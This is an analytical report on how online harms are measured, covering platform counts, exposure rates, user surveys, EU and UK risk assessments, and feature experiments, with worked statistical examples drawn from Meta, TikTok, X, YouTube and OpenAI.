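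OpenAI's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse material, rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold increase. The number of pieces of content in those reports rose 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. OpenAI attributed the growth to more users, more features that accept images and greater capacity to review what people upload. The first two bring in more attempts at misuse, and the third catches a larger share of them. None of the three is a measure of how likely ChatGPT is to comply with a request for such material.

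A count of bans also treats each account as a separate case. In February 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that the person behind a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had opened a second ChatGPT account after the company banned the first. Any table of enforcement actions would have counted that ban as a success. Measuring the system's design would mean assessing how easily a banned user can return.

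### X's response times

In May 2026 X promised to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content in the UK within 24 hours on average, measured over three months, and to review at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Ofcom (2026) accepted these commitments, which X must support with quarterly data for a year.

The targets measure how quickly X reaches a decision. A company that rejected every report after one minute would meet both. So would a company that took two hours to decide 90% of reports and more than eight days to decide the rest, because its average would be about 22 hours. The targets also cover only what users report through a dedicated tool, so a post that nobody reports doesn't affect whether X meets them.

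People can easily mistake this kind of target for an outcome. Good Law Project's *Ofcom to take action against X over illegal posts following our complaint* said Ofcom had forced X to "remove" at least 85% of reported hate and terror posts within 48 hours, but X had only agreed to "review and assess" them.

X met both targets in its first quarterly report, which Ofcom (2026) discussed in an October statement. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* reports that the average response time seemed to have improved since earlier in the year. But Ofcom still doubted that X was removing illegal hate and terrorist content effectively and planned to check X's figures with its own tests. It had also heard mixed accounts of whether X was keeping its promise to work with outside experts. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also reports that Ofcom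 remained concerned despite the faster responses.

Six days after the statement, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that X was a good early example of a company that had changed its behaviour (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). His view is compatible with Ofcom's concerns if X has become faster but not much more accurate.

Good Law Project and the campaign group Hope Not Hate had earlier, in March, given Ofcom evidence in which X had removed only 3.3% of posts and accounts belonging to designated terrorist organisations and known terrorists. This figure is closer to a measure of outcomes than response times are. The campaigners compiled the evidence themselves, so the percentage may not represent X as a whole, and X could dispute whether each item was illegal. Still, repeating this with a fresh random sample would probably reveal more about X's moderation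 than another quarter of response times.

### An outside count of deepfakes

Researchers can also count harmful material without a platform's help, as Shultz and colleagues did in their October 2026 audit of the European Parliament. They reported that deepfake pornography depicted, or was "associated with", one in six women members. They used Google's search tools and did not download any of the images.

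The word "associated" is used broadly here. Besides the eight members with manipulated images online and the 22 on gateway pages, the researchers found 11 whose names led to an active page, raw material or a request in a forum. These groups include at most 41 people, so at least nine of the 50 affected members were counted only because of leftover search results. Some of these results pointed to websites that authorities had seized, and others to content that could no longer be found. The researchers accept that some of this content may never have existed, because websites misuse politicians' names to attract visitors.

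All eight members with images still online were women, or roughly one in 35 of the female members. This figure better estimates how many women had a sexual deepfake available on these sites at the time. The one-in-six figure is more useful for measuring a different harm, because a constituent who searches for a politician and finds a link to an undressing app may think less of her whether or not an image exists.

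Both figures are probably too low as estimates for the whole internet. The researchers chose the sites, Google does not index everything, and a search for a name misses images that nobody has labelled. The count also can't show which generator made an image or how many requests the generator refused. It is still relevant to the design of search, because Google returned results from one seized site for ten members nearly four months after the seizure, so taking the site offline did not remove it from Google's results.

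### How platforms estimate exposure

To measure how much harm reaches people, a regulator needs to know what they saw. In February 2026 Ofcom asked several companies how many posts they had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the three companies took Ofcom to court over the requests. X called its notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. Ofcom said it needed the data to judge whether the new regime was working.

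Meta and YouTube already publish exposure rates of their own. Meta's calculation is:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content / estimated views of all content

Meta samples views, and reviewers decide whether the content in each one broke Meta's rules. Because Meta samples views instead of posts, a bullying post that a million people saw counts a million times as much as a post that one person saw, and a post that Meta removed before anyone saw it does not count. YouTube's "violative view rate" works in much the same way for videos. YouTube estimated the rate at 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020, down from 0.63% to 0.72% three years earlier. Its estimates since then have been nearer 0.1%.

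Measuring rates this low requires large samples. Suppose 0.1% of views are of violating content. A random sample of 10,000 views would contain about ten violations, and the 95% margin of error would be roughly 0.06 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 0.01 points would take about 380,000 views, and somebody would have to review each one.

Meta reduces the work for some harms by sampling more heavily where violations are likely and then adjusting for the imbalance. For example, a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) might flag 1% of views as suspicious, of which 5% turn out to be violations. Among the other 99% of views, only 0.05% might be violations. The overall rate is then:

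(0.01 × 5%) + (0.99 × 0.05%) ≈ 0.1%

About half of the violations in this example are in views that the classifier did not flag, so a company that reviewed only flagged views would underestimate violations by about half without noticing.

A sampled exposure rate avoids the biggest weakness of a count, because the rate does not rise when a provider searches harder for violations. The exposure rate would fall for the provider of System A, which reported more incidents after it made its generator safer. The rate also reflects parts of the design that a removal count misses, such as whether the recommendation algorithm promotes violating posts before moderators reach them.

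An exposure rate depends on what people post as well as on what the platform removes. Meta's rate for bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a burst of violating posts in March. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) distinguishes samples of what people upload from samples of what remains after moderation. A platform that published both could show how much its safeguards remove, which would help to separate users' behaviour from the platform's.

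The rate also depends on how reviewers label the samples. Meta's rates for nudity and for violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta said this was largely because changes to reviewers' training and the way their work was organised had affected their labelling, so users may not have seen more of this content than before.

An average can also hide a serious problem for a small group. Meta would find a rate of 0.1% if one in every thousand of each user's views were harmful, but also if 1% of users had harmful material in a tenth of their views and everyone else saw none. The second pattern would be much more worrying for content about self-harm, and a personalised recommendation algorithm could easily produce it. Publishing the rate for the most exposed 1% of users would show which pattern had occurred.

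### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI published exposure rates for ChatGPT in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The rates cover people's states of mind, so most of the conversations counted break no rule.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
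| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two columns do not always cover the same thing. For suicide, the user figure covers only users with explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people. The share over a whole year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed these signs every week, to 52 times that, or 7.8%, if different people did each week. A company could therefore make its figure look small or alarming by choosing the period it covers.

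These rates can't show that ChatGPT causes crises. About one in twenty American adults report having had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, according to the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in distress. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are in crisis. Assessing ChatGPT's design requires knowing how it responded. OpenAI estimated that an update to its model had reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80% across these areas. This is closer to a measure of design, but readers can't tell from a percentage reduction how common inadequate responses were before the update.

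OpenAI rightly warned that small differences in measurement could have a large effect on its figures because the conversations are so rare.

### Why rare harms are hard to measure automatically

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so a company may use a classifier to label them. Two numbers describe how well it works. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag.

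Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. That makes 1,089 flagged conversations, of which only about one in twelve is harmful. The observed rate is therefore about 1.09%, nearly 11 times the true rate.

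If the company knows how often its classifier makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the result with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is correct.

The formula works only if the company knows the specificity very precisely. If it believes the specificity is 99.1% when it is really 99%, the formula gives 0.21%, more than double the true rate. If it believes the specificity is 98.9%, the formula gives a slightly negative rate, which is impossible. To measure the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, the company would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations by hand. It would have to repeat this whenever it changed the classifier, and perhaps whenever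 users changed how they talk.

Trends have the same problem. If the true rate in the example doubled to 0.2%, the observed rate would only rise from 1.09% to 1.18%. A fall in specificity from 99% to 98.9% would produce almost the same rise with no change in harm. Anyone tracking the uncorrected figure on a dashboard could therefore overlook a real increase in harm, or mistake the effect of a software update for one.

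OpenAI's 0.15% figure can't have come from a single classifier with 99% specificity, because that would have wrongly flagged about 1% of users. But even if a system wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand, those mistakes would make up two thirds of the 0.15%. Missed cases lower the estimate, so the published figure could be too high or too low. A company can estimate both kinds of mistake by having people check random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, although the reviewers will sometimes disagree.

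### Asking users what happened

Exposure rates usually depend on someone deciding that a piece of content breaks a rule or matches a definition. Surveys instead ask users about their experiences, including ones that no rule covers. The best-known example is Meta's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, an internal Instagram survey from 2021. It became public largely through Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to advise Instagram on users' wellbeing. Béjar testified about it to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023.

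The survey asked users about specific experiences, often within the previous seven days. For example, it asked whether they had seen "nudity or sexual images on Instagram" that they did not want to see, and whether anyone had made unwanted sexual advances towards them. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 13% reported such an advance in the previous week.

In a 2023 lawsuit, a group of US states set the survey beside the exposure rates that Meta published for the third quarter of 2021:

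| Harm on Instagram | Meta's published share of views | Surveyed users, previous seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying | 0.05–0.06% | 28.3% had witnessed it; 8.1% had been a target |
| Suicide and self-harm | Under 0.05% | 6.7% had seen it |

The states argued that Meta had misled the public by publishing low exposure rates while it knew of higher figures from user surveys. Meta replied that exposure rates and surveys of users' perceptions measure different things.

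Meta is right about that, and the difference in units explains a surprising amount of the gap. If a share *p* of views contain bullying and a user has *n* views in a week, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.055%, someone who viewed 600 posts a week, or fewer than 90 a day, would have a 28% chance. The published rate is therefore compatible with more than a quarter of users seeing bullying every week. The calculation assumes that bullying is spread evenly, and fewer people would see it if it were concentrated in certain accounts.

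The states still have a point, because hardly anyone who reads that 0.05% of views contain bullying would guess that a quarter of users might come across it in a week. Meta could have published both numbers, and a parent would probably have found the share of users more useful.

Units account for only part of the difference. Meta's reviewers apply its written rules, which may allow a cruel remark, while a teenager who answers a survey uses her own idea of bullying. Reviewers may also lack the context to tell whether "nice dress" is a compliment or part of a campaign against somebody, which often only the people involved know. A share of views also gives little weight to the target, because a message that ruins one girl's week may have had only one view. Views are the wrong measure for unwanted sexual advances in private messages.

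In an October 2021 email to Meta's leaders, Béjar wrote that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days. Only 1% of them reported it, and Instagram took down the content in 2% of the reported cases. Out of 10,000 users with a bad experience, this would mean 100 reports and two removals. A count of successful reports would therefore have left out nearly all of the harm that users described.

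Critics of surveys have reasonable objections. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in testimony that became public in 2026 that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". People may misremember when something happened, and can easily include an upsetting event from last month in an answer about last week. They may interpret a question more broadly than its author intended. People who have had a bad experience may also be more willing to take part. If only 10% of the invited users responded and 28% of those had witnessed bullying, the share among everyone invited could be as low as 2.8% or as high as 92.8%. The extremes are very unlikely, but a larger sample would not rule them out.

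These objections are strongest when the question is whether Instagram hosted illegal or rule-breaking posts, since a survey gives reviewers no post to check. They are weaker when the harm is the experience itself. If a 14-year-old says an adult's messages made her uncomfortable, it matters little whether a reviewer would have found a violation. Companies can also reduce some of the problems by asking about a short period, describing specific behaviour instead of using words like "harassment", and checking whether people who respond late give different answers.

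### Which claims each measure can support

A single verified image can prove that a harm occurs, and a count of them can set a minimum on how often. Trends, comparisons between services and claims about cause require much more:

| | Trend | Comparison between services | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Only if rules, detection and reporting stay the same | Rarely | No |
| Exposure rate | Yes, if rules, sampling and labelling stay the same | Only with shared definitions and comparable units | Not alone |
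| Survey | Yes, if wording and recruitment stay the same | Yes, if the same people answer the same questions about each service | Not alone |

Surveys are better than counts or exposure rates for comparing services because an outsider can run them without using any company's definitions. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California, for example, has asked a panel of American adults whether they had recently had a negative experience on each of several platforms. But the answers also depend on who uses a platform and for how long. A platform with many teenagers may produce more bad experiences than one for job-seekers even if it is better designed, and someone who spends three hours a day on a service has more chances to see something unpleasant.

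Claims about cause are the hardest to support, even when several measures are available. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and stopped using automated systems to look for many less serious violations. In the following quarter, it removed about a third less content than in the quarter before. It also reported about half as many mistaken removals in the United States and the small rise in bullying on Facebook described earlier. A supporter could say that Meta had stopped suppressing legitimate speech with almost no added harm, while a critic could say that bullying became more common as soon as Meta relaxed enforcement.

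The figures are consistent with both explanations. Meta blamed the rise in bullying on a burst of posts in March. That burst might have happened under the old policy too, or it might have been smaller if Meta had still been scanning for such posts. The comparison is even less informative for hateful conduct, because some posts that counted as violations in December were within the rules by February. Meta could have measured the effect of the change by keeping a randomly chosen group of users under the old policy for a few months and having reviewers judge what both groups saw by the same rules.

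## What providers' risk assessments show

In a risk assessment, a provider is supposed to weigh counts, exposure rates and surveys, judge how well its safeguards work and state how much risk is left. Very large services published these assessments under the Digital Services Act in late 2024, late 2025 and late 2026. In the UK, Ofcom has reviewed more than 100 assessments that providers sent it in 2025. Outside readers have learned a great deal from these documents about which safeguards exist, but very little about whether they work.

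### How a provider scores a risk

Most large platforms follow roughly the same steps. A social network with a built-in image generator might:

1. list the harms that could occur, such as sexual deepfakes of its users;
2. score how likely and how severe each harm would be without safeguards, which together give the *inherent risk*;
3. judge how far its filters, bans and other safeguards reduce that risk;
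4. state the *residual risk*, meaning whatever it thinks remains.

*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a paper from Berlin's Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, describes a simple example, Pinterest's 2024 assessment of illegal content. On four-point scales, Pinterest scored the likelihood as 2 ("possible") and the severity as 3 ("significant"), which gave a medium inherent risk. It then judged that its controls reduced the risk to low.

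A provider needs some rule for combining likelihood with severity. Organisations in many fields multiply the two scores, though platforms may use other rules. Multiplication can give very different risks the same score. On five-point scales, a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) and a frequent nuisance (5 × 1) both score 5.

Suppose the lowest likelihood means that one user in a million suffers the harm each year, and the highest means one in ten. On a service with 50 million users, the catastrophe might be adults grooming and abusing 50 children, and the nuisance might be 5 million people each receiving a spam message. Hardly anyone would give these the same priority. Their scores match because each scale reduces enormous differences to five steps. One likelihood is 100,000 times the other, but its score is only five times as high.

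A provider can avoid this tie by treating every catastrophic harm as high-risk, however rare it is. But readers still can't check the rating unless they know what "rare" means in numbers and what evidence supports the estimate.

Estimating how much safeguards reduce risk is harder still. Nobody runs a large platform with its safeguards switched off, so the provider has to estimate the inherent risk without being able to observe it. It also has to estimate how effective the safeguards are, and small differences matter a lot. A provider could describe safeguards as strong whether they stop 90% or 99% of attempts at misuse, but out of 10,000 attempts, 1,000 would get through in the first case and 100 in the second.

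Meta's 2024 ratings show how much can depend on this step. Watolla reports them on a scale where tier 5 is the worst:

| Illegal content | Facebook, before and after safeguards | Instagram, before and after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 |

On Facebook, all three harms end up in the same tier. Meta may well have much better tools against child abuse images than against counterfeit goods, since it can compare uploads with databases of known images. But a filter reduces the number of images without making the remaining ones less harmful. A reader would need to know roughly how many images get through to judge whether a drop of three tiers is justified, and the ratings don't include that.

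The ratings are also hard to compare between companies. Snapchat scores severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google uses no numerical scale. Tier numbers also run in opposite directions. Tier 2 is near the bottom of Meta's scale, whereas X puts critical and high residual risks in Tier 1 and medium ones in Tier 2.

ECNL, a civil society organisation that works on civic freedoms, examined assessments by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026). It found that X did not disclose the criteria that separate its risk tiers. TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" in 2025 without explaining how it did so. The rating covers rights as different as privacy and free expression, so readers can't tell which right TikTok thinks its service endangers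 most.

### Bad actors and design

Article 34 covers design as well as use, but most of the 19 services that published reports in the first round wrote mainly about what users post, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Snap, for example, spent seven pages on risks to physical and mental well-being but did not consider how Snapchat's own features might contribute. Those features include disappearing messages and a tool that recommends adults to minors as contacts. YouTube did better by considering whether its design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children. It listed screen-time limits among its safeguards but did not say whether they reduced the risk.

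The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy looked for progress in the second round. Their report, *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), covers risks to elections and civic debate, and distinguishes two ways of explaining them. A "misuse" explanation blames bad actors, such as foreign governments that spread disinformation. A "structural" explanation looks at the platform's own choices, such as a ranking algorithm that promotes whatever keeps people engaged. The groups found that every platform still relied mainly on misuse. They rated the reports from "very weak" to "very strong" on four benchmarks, two of which bear most directly on measurement:

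| Service | Analysis of its own design | Whether outsiders can judge its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Weak | Very weak |
| Google Search and YouTube | Weak | Weak |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak |
| X | Limited | Weak |

"Limited" is the middle of the scale, and no service scored higher than that on any benchmark. Like the platforms' own scores, these ratings are hard to check, because the groups list the questions they asked but not what separates "weak" from "limited". Their more specific findings are easier to check. For instance, they found no baseline figures, no measurable outcomes for safeguards and no comparison with alternatives a platform could have chosen.

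Platforms have reason to write about bad actors, who cause many of these harms, but how much harm they cause often depends on the platform's design. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election after reports of a campaign to promote one candidate on TikTok. The European Commission then opened an investigation into TikTok's recommender systems and the risk that coordinated groups could manipulate them, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Fake accounts are misuse, but the ranking algorithm determines whether their videos reach a thousand people or a million. TikTok's own report included eight pages on elections and civic debate. A useful assessment would estimate how widely a network of fake accounts can spread a video before TikTok stops it.

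The European Commission has since objected more directly to how TikTok assessed its design. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok did not adequately assess how infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations could harm its users' well-being. The finding is preliminary and could still change.

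### The figures that platforms publish

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group published an early analysis of the first round of risk assessment reports in March 2025. Civil society groups often complained that the reports lacked figures for checking the risks and safeguards. Later reports contain more numbers, but many of them don't measure what platforms cite them as evidence for.

X called its measures against illegal content "robust and proactive". The only supporting figure ECNL found was for a label that X puts on posts whose reach it has restricted. Between July 2024 and June 2025, users appealed about 2% of these labels, and X reversed 1% of those it reviewed on appeal. X concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. Out of 100,000 labelled posts, that would be 2,000 appeals and 20 reversals. The calculation leaves out illegal posts that X never labelled, as well as the 98,000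 labelled posts whose authors did not appeal, some of whom may not have noticed the label or thought an appeal worthwhile.

By the same calculation, YouTube's moderation would be only 49% accurate, because it received 483,750 complaints about its moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 and reversed 247,357 of them. A platform that rejected every appeal would score 100%. ECNL fairly reads the reversals as a sign of a high error rate among the decisions that users challenged, but the reversals don't show that X moderates better than YouTube. People with good grounds are more likely to appeal, and YouTube may be more willing to admit mistakes.

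TikTok presents its proactive removals, those made before anyone reports a post, as evidence that its moderation works. ECNL objects that the number means little without an estimate of how much illegal content TikTok missed and how many lawful posts it removed by mistake. Estimating from a sample how often users see each kind of illegal content would help show how much TikTok missed, and rechecking a random sample of removals would help show how many were mistakes.

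TikTok also reported that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out particular hashtags or keywords by March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg (2026) point out in *Measuring Risk*, a later Knight-Georgetown Institute paper, that readers can't tell whether this is a success. As a very large service, TikTok has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so fewer than 6% had used the filter. That might be enough if those users were the people who most needed it, but TikTok's figure doesn't show who they were.

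The 2026 reports published so far cover more kinds of harm than earlier ones. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Snapchat added the risks of children under 13 using its service and of criminals recruiting minors there. Google added the risks of people discussing suicide with AI and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X discussed AI-made intimate images mostly as material from elsewhere, despite the investigation into Grok.

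The new figures are often as hard to interpret as the old ones. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this covered all the AI-generated videos on TikTok. TikTok would have labelled about 95% of them if users posted 80 million, but only about 10% if users posted 750 million. Checking a random sample of videos for missing labels would give a much better estimate of the share labelled.

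### What the companies knew

Platforms often have better data than they publish. Chapman and Steinberg compared Meta's and TikTok's EU risk assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits over harm to young people. Both companies' assessments describe tools that help users limit their time online. The internal documents show that many of the companies' safety tools were used by fewer than 2% of minors. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use its optional reminders to take a break.

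Low adoption limits how much a safeguard can reduce total risk. If 2% of minors use a tool and it removes all of the risk for each of them, total risk falls by only about 2%, unless those users were at unusually high risk. A provider that lowered its risk rating by a whole tier because of such a tool would greatly overstate the tool's effect. Readers of the published report often learn only that the tool exists, which isn't enough to spot the mistake.

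TikTok's managers also limited how well the screen-time tools could work, because they would accept a fall of no more than 5% in the time that minors and excessive users spent on the app. Product teams tracked the tools against that limit. In TikTok's internal data, the most active tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app. For someone at that level, a 5% cut is 12 minutes, which leaves almost four hours. TikTok's staff classed use of six hours or more a day as "objective harmful usage", but a user at six hours would still spend five hours and 42 minutes on the app after a 5% cut.

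These documents have limits as evidence. Plaintiffs chose many of them, some are several years old, and much of the data covers only American users. The companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. Use of the safeguards may also have increased since, particularly where a company has switched one on by default. Even so, the documents show that both companies could measure how many people used a safeguard and what it changed.

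### The European Board's reports

The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the EU's national regulators, must report each year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them. It published its first report in November 2025 and its second in July 2026. The second draws on the published assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, along with audits, research and submissions from civil society. Risks to minors were among the most prominent, and every provider identified risks from illegal content.

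Neither report identifies a best practice. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) explains that the law is still at an early stage, and warns that a safeguard's popularity does not show that it works. Platforms may choose a safeguard because it is cheap or easy to add. The Board's example is screen-time tools, and the American documents suggest that its caution was justified. The Board also reports that some civil society groups want platforms to publish the results of experiments on risky features, which would be more informative than another list of safeguards.

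Watolla's paper criticises the Board's first report for summarising the platforms' assessments instead of examining them. The Board did not work out which risks occurred most often, or how they varied between services and countries, although the law requires both. It listed safeguards without judging whether they were effective, and rarely made clear which sources supported which claims. The second report partly addresses this by grouping safeguards by type of service, such as marketplaces and pornography sites. Most of the criticism still applies, since the second report does not rank risks or evaluate safeguards.

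The Board says that its report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". Watolla quotes this sentence but argues that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised, which seems mistaken. The Board's reports have a different problem. They describe what could go wrong without covering the harms that occurred, so nobody can tell from them whether the harms that platforms rated as unlikely turned out to be rare.

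Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy worry about the Board's restraint. If regulators describe current practice every year without criticising it, companies may conclude that they only need to improve their paperwork.

### The UK's first-year records

Ofcom can require a provider to hand over its full assessment, so the regulator does not depend on what companies choose to publish. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) covers 104 records from the first year of duties under the UK's Online Safety Act. According to *New Year New Risk Assessment*, a summary by the law firm Katten, 72 of these assessed illegal content and 32 assessed risks to children, and together they ran to more than 10,000 pages. Ofcom chose mostly large or risky services, so the records aren't representative of the estimated 100,000 services the Act covers.

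Almost all the providers met the procedural requirements, and many of the records were high quality. But 69 of the 104 named nobody as responsible for the assessment. Ofcom asked 11 providers to revisit their records and five to reconsider their risk levels, and took enforcement action against two.

The gaps resemble those in the EU reports. Most providers identified the features that Ofcom associates with higher risk, such as encrypted messaging, but few worked out how those features affected their own services. Providers also gave surprisingly little information about whether their safeguards worked. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*, another law firm's summary, adds that the explanations were especially weak for content moderation and recommender systems, which are probably the most important safeguards on a social network.

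Many providers also lacked evidence about harms that their rules did not mention, such as coercive behaviour and foreign interference. A company that records only breaches of its rules will count no incidents of these harms, and could easily mistake that for safety. Ofcom wants providers to support a low risk rating with evidence, and to explain why if they treat missing data as a sign that no harm occurred.

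In *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), the Molly Rose Foundation, a UK charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, argues that platforms systematically play down their risks. It highlights a major platform that rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed. No platform rated itself high-risk for content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders, and the vast majority rated themselves low-risk for suicide and self-harm.

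The Foundation contrasts these ratings with its own research, in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen such content across six of the largest sites in the previous week. That figure doesn't show how risky each site is, but at least one must have exposed more than 5% of these teenagers that week, since even a third split evenly among six sites is more than 5% each. A "low" rating for all of these harms seems hard to justify for that site. However, respondents may have defined harmful content more broadly than the platforms did.

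Providers have a reason to choose low ratings, because a higher rating can oblige them to adopt more safeguards and can make an honest provider look worse than its rivals. *What can we learn*, a guide for games companies by the law firm Wiggin, describes a games company that rated its residual risk of hate speech as high despite its moderation and user controls. It did so because of the size of its service and the reports it received about voice chat. Ofcom presented this as good practice, but a ranking of games companies by their own ratings would probably have put this company near the bottom.

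The Foundation also criticised Ofcom for relying on private discussions with platforms instead of quick, public enforcement. Those discussions seem to have had some effect. Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) reports that all 11 platforms with serious problems submitted revised assessments or further information. Snapchat materially improved its assessment of illegal content after Ofcom's enforcement team intervened, and must now adopt a broad range of safeguards to match the risks it identified. This shows that Ofcom can get a provider to improve its risk assessment, but not yet that Snapchat's users encounter less illegal content.

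For the second year, Ofcom demanded more than 70 assessments from 30 providers, covering 43 services, by 31 July 2026. It also asked each provider to name the person responsible. As of early December 2026, Ofcom does not appear to have published its findings from this round.

### Reasons for publishing less

Providers have some good reasons to withhold information. If a platform revealed how many complaints trigger an account review, such as five, or what score makes its classifier block an image, abusers could try to stay just below the limit. A detailed description of how it detects fake accounts would help the people who run them. Article 42 of the Digital Services Act therefore lets providers publish a version of a report without confidential information or details that would make the service less secure. They must still send the complete version to the Commission and the national regulator.

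A figure missing from a published report may therefore appear in the complete one. But redaction can't explain all the missing figures, because Ofcom asked for providers' own records and still found little evidence that safeguards worked. Many of the figures reviewers want would also be useless to an abuser. A spammer, for example, gains nothing from learning what share of teenagers set a screen-time limit, or how many people a harm must affect before X moves it from Tier 2 to Tier 1.

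Providers can also argue that the methods are still developing, and regulators partly agree. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission fined Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million in 2026 over inadequate risk assessments, but counted the law's novelty in AliExpress's favour. The argument is convincing for harms such as damage to civic debate, which have no agreed measure, but much less so for screen-time tools, whose use the companies were already tracking.

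ECNL found that the reports became better organised and easier to read over three years, but their content did not meaningfully improve. It wants the Commission to specify the data that platforms must disclose. Until then, a company that volunteers an unflattering figure invites questions that its competitors avoid, so most will probably wait for others to disclose first.

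## Experiments and test accounts on platform features

Risk assessments list many safeguards but rarely show what effect any of them has. The most direct way to measure that effect is to change one feature and keep everything else the same. A platform can run such an experiment on millions of its users. Outsiders can run *test accounts*, which imitate users and record what a service shows or allows, or they can use a browser tool to rearrange volunteers' feeds.

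### Isolating one feature

Suppose a video company wants to know whether autoplay keeps teenagers up at night. It could turn autoplay off for a random half of its teenage users. The two halves would be alike on average in everything except autoplay, so a difference in night-time use too large to be chance would be due to autoplay. Comparing teenagers who chose to turn autoplay off with those who left it on would tell the company less, because those who turn it off probably care more about sleep to begin with. Companies run random experiments like this all the time and call them A/B tests.

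Companies also have enough users to detect small effects. If teenagers' daily use has a standard deviation of 100 minutes, a company needs about 71,000 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 minutes. TikTok has about 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), so it could easily find that many teenagers, but a university could not.

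With test accounts, a researcher controls everything the "user" does. Two accounts might have the same age, location and type of phone, but one lingers on videos about dieting. If the feeds of many such pairs diverge in the same way, the difference comes from how the recommender responds to lingering. This method suits TikTok particularly well. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains that TikTok's "For You" feed starts by drawing inferences from signals such as viewing time, instead of asking new users whom they want to follow.

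Researchers can run experiments on real people with a browser tool that intercepts the posts a platform sends, scores them and reorders them before the volunteer sees them. The platform doesn't need to cooperate, but the method is much harder to use in phone apps, where most people watch TikTok.

### The amplification ratio

Researchers can summarise a feed test with an *amplification ratio*:

amplification ratio = share of a harm category in the feed / its share in a baseline feed

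Suppose a test account simulates a teenager who lingers on sad videos, and 6% of the videos recommended to it are about self-harm. If the share is 0.5% for an account that watches everything equally, the simulated teenager's share is 12 times as high. A teenager who watched 500 videos a day would see 30 about self-harm instead of two or three.

The ratio doesn't show how much harmful material anyone sees. Shares of 0.06% and 0.005% also give a ratio of 12, but the same teenager would then see one such video about every three days. Anyone who publishes a ratio should therefore publish both shares.

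The baseline also determines what an experiment measures. Comparison with a neutral account shows how the feed reacts to one user's behaviour, while comparison with a random sample of uploads shows the effect of the ranking as a whole. A third baseline is what users would choose for themselves. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a test of Twitter's friend recommendations in which accounts that ignored the recommender ended up with more homogeneous networks than accounts that used it. With a politically balanced baseline, researchers would have attributed to the recommender some narrowness that users would have produced without it.

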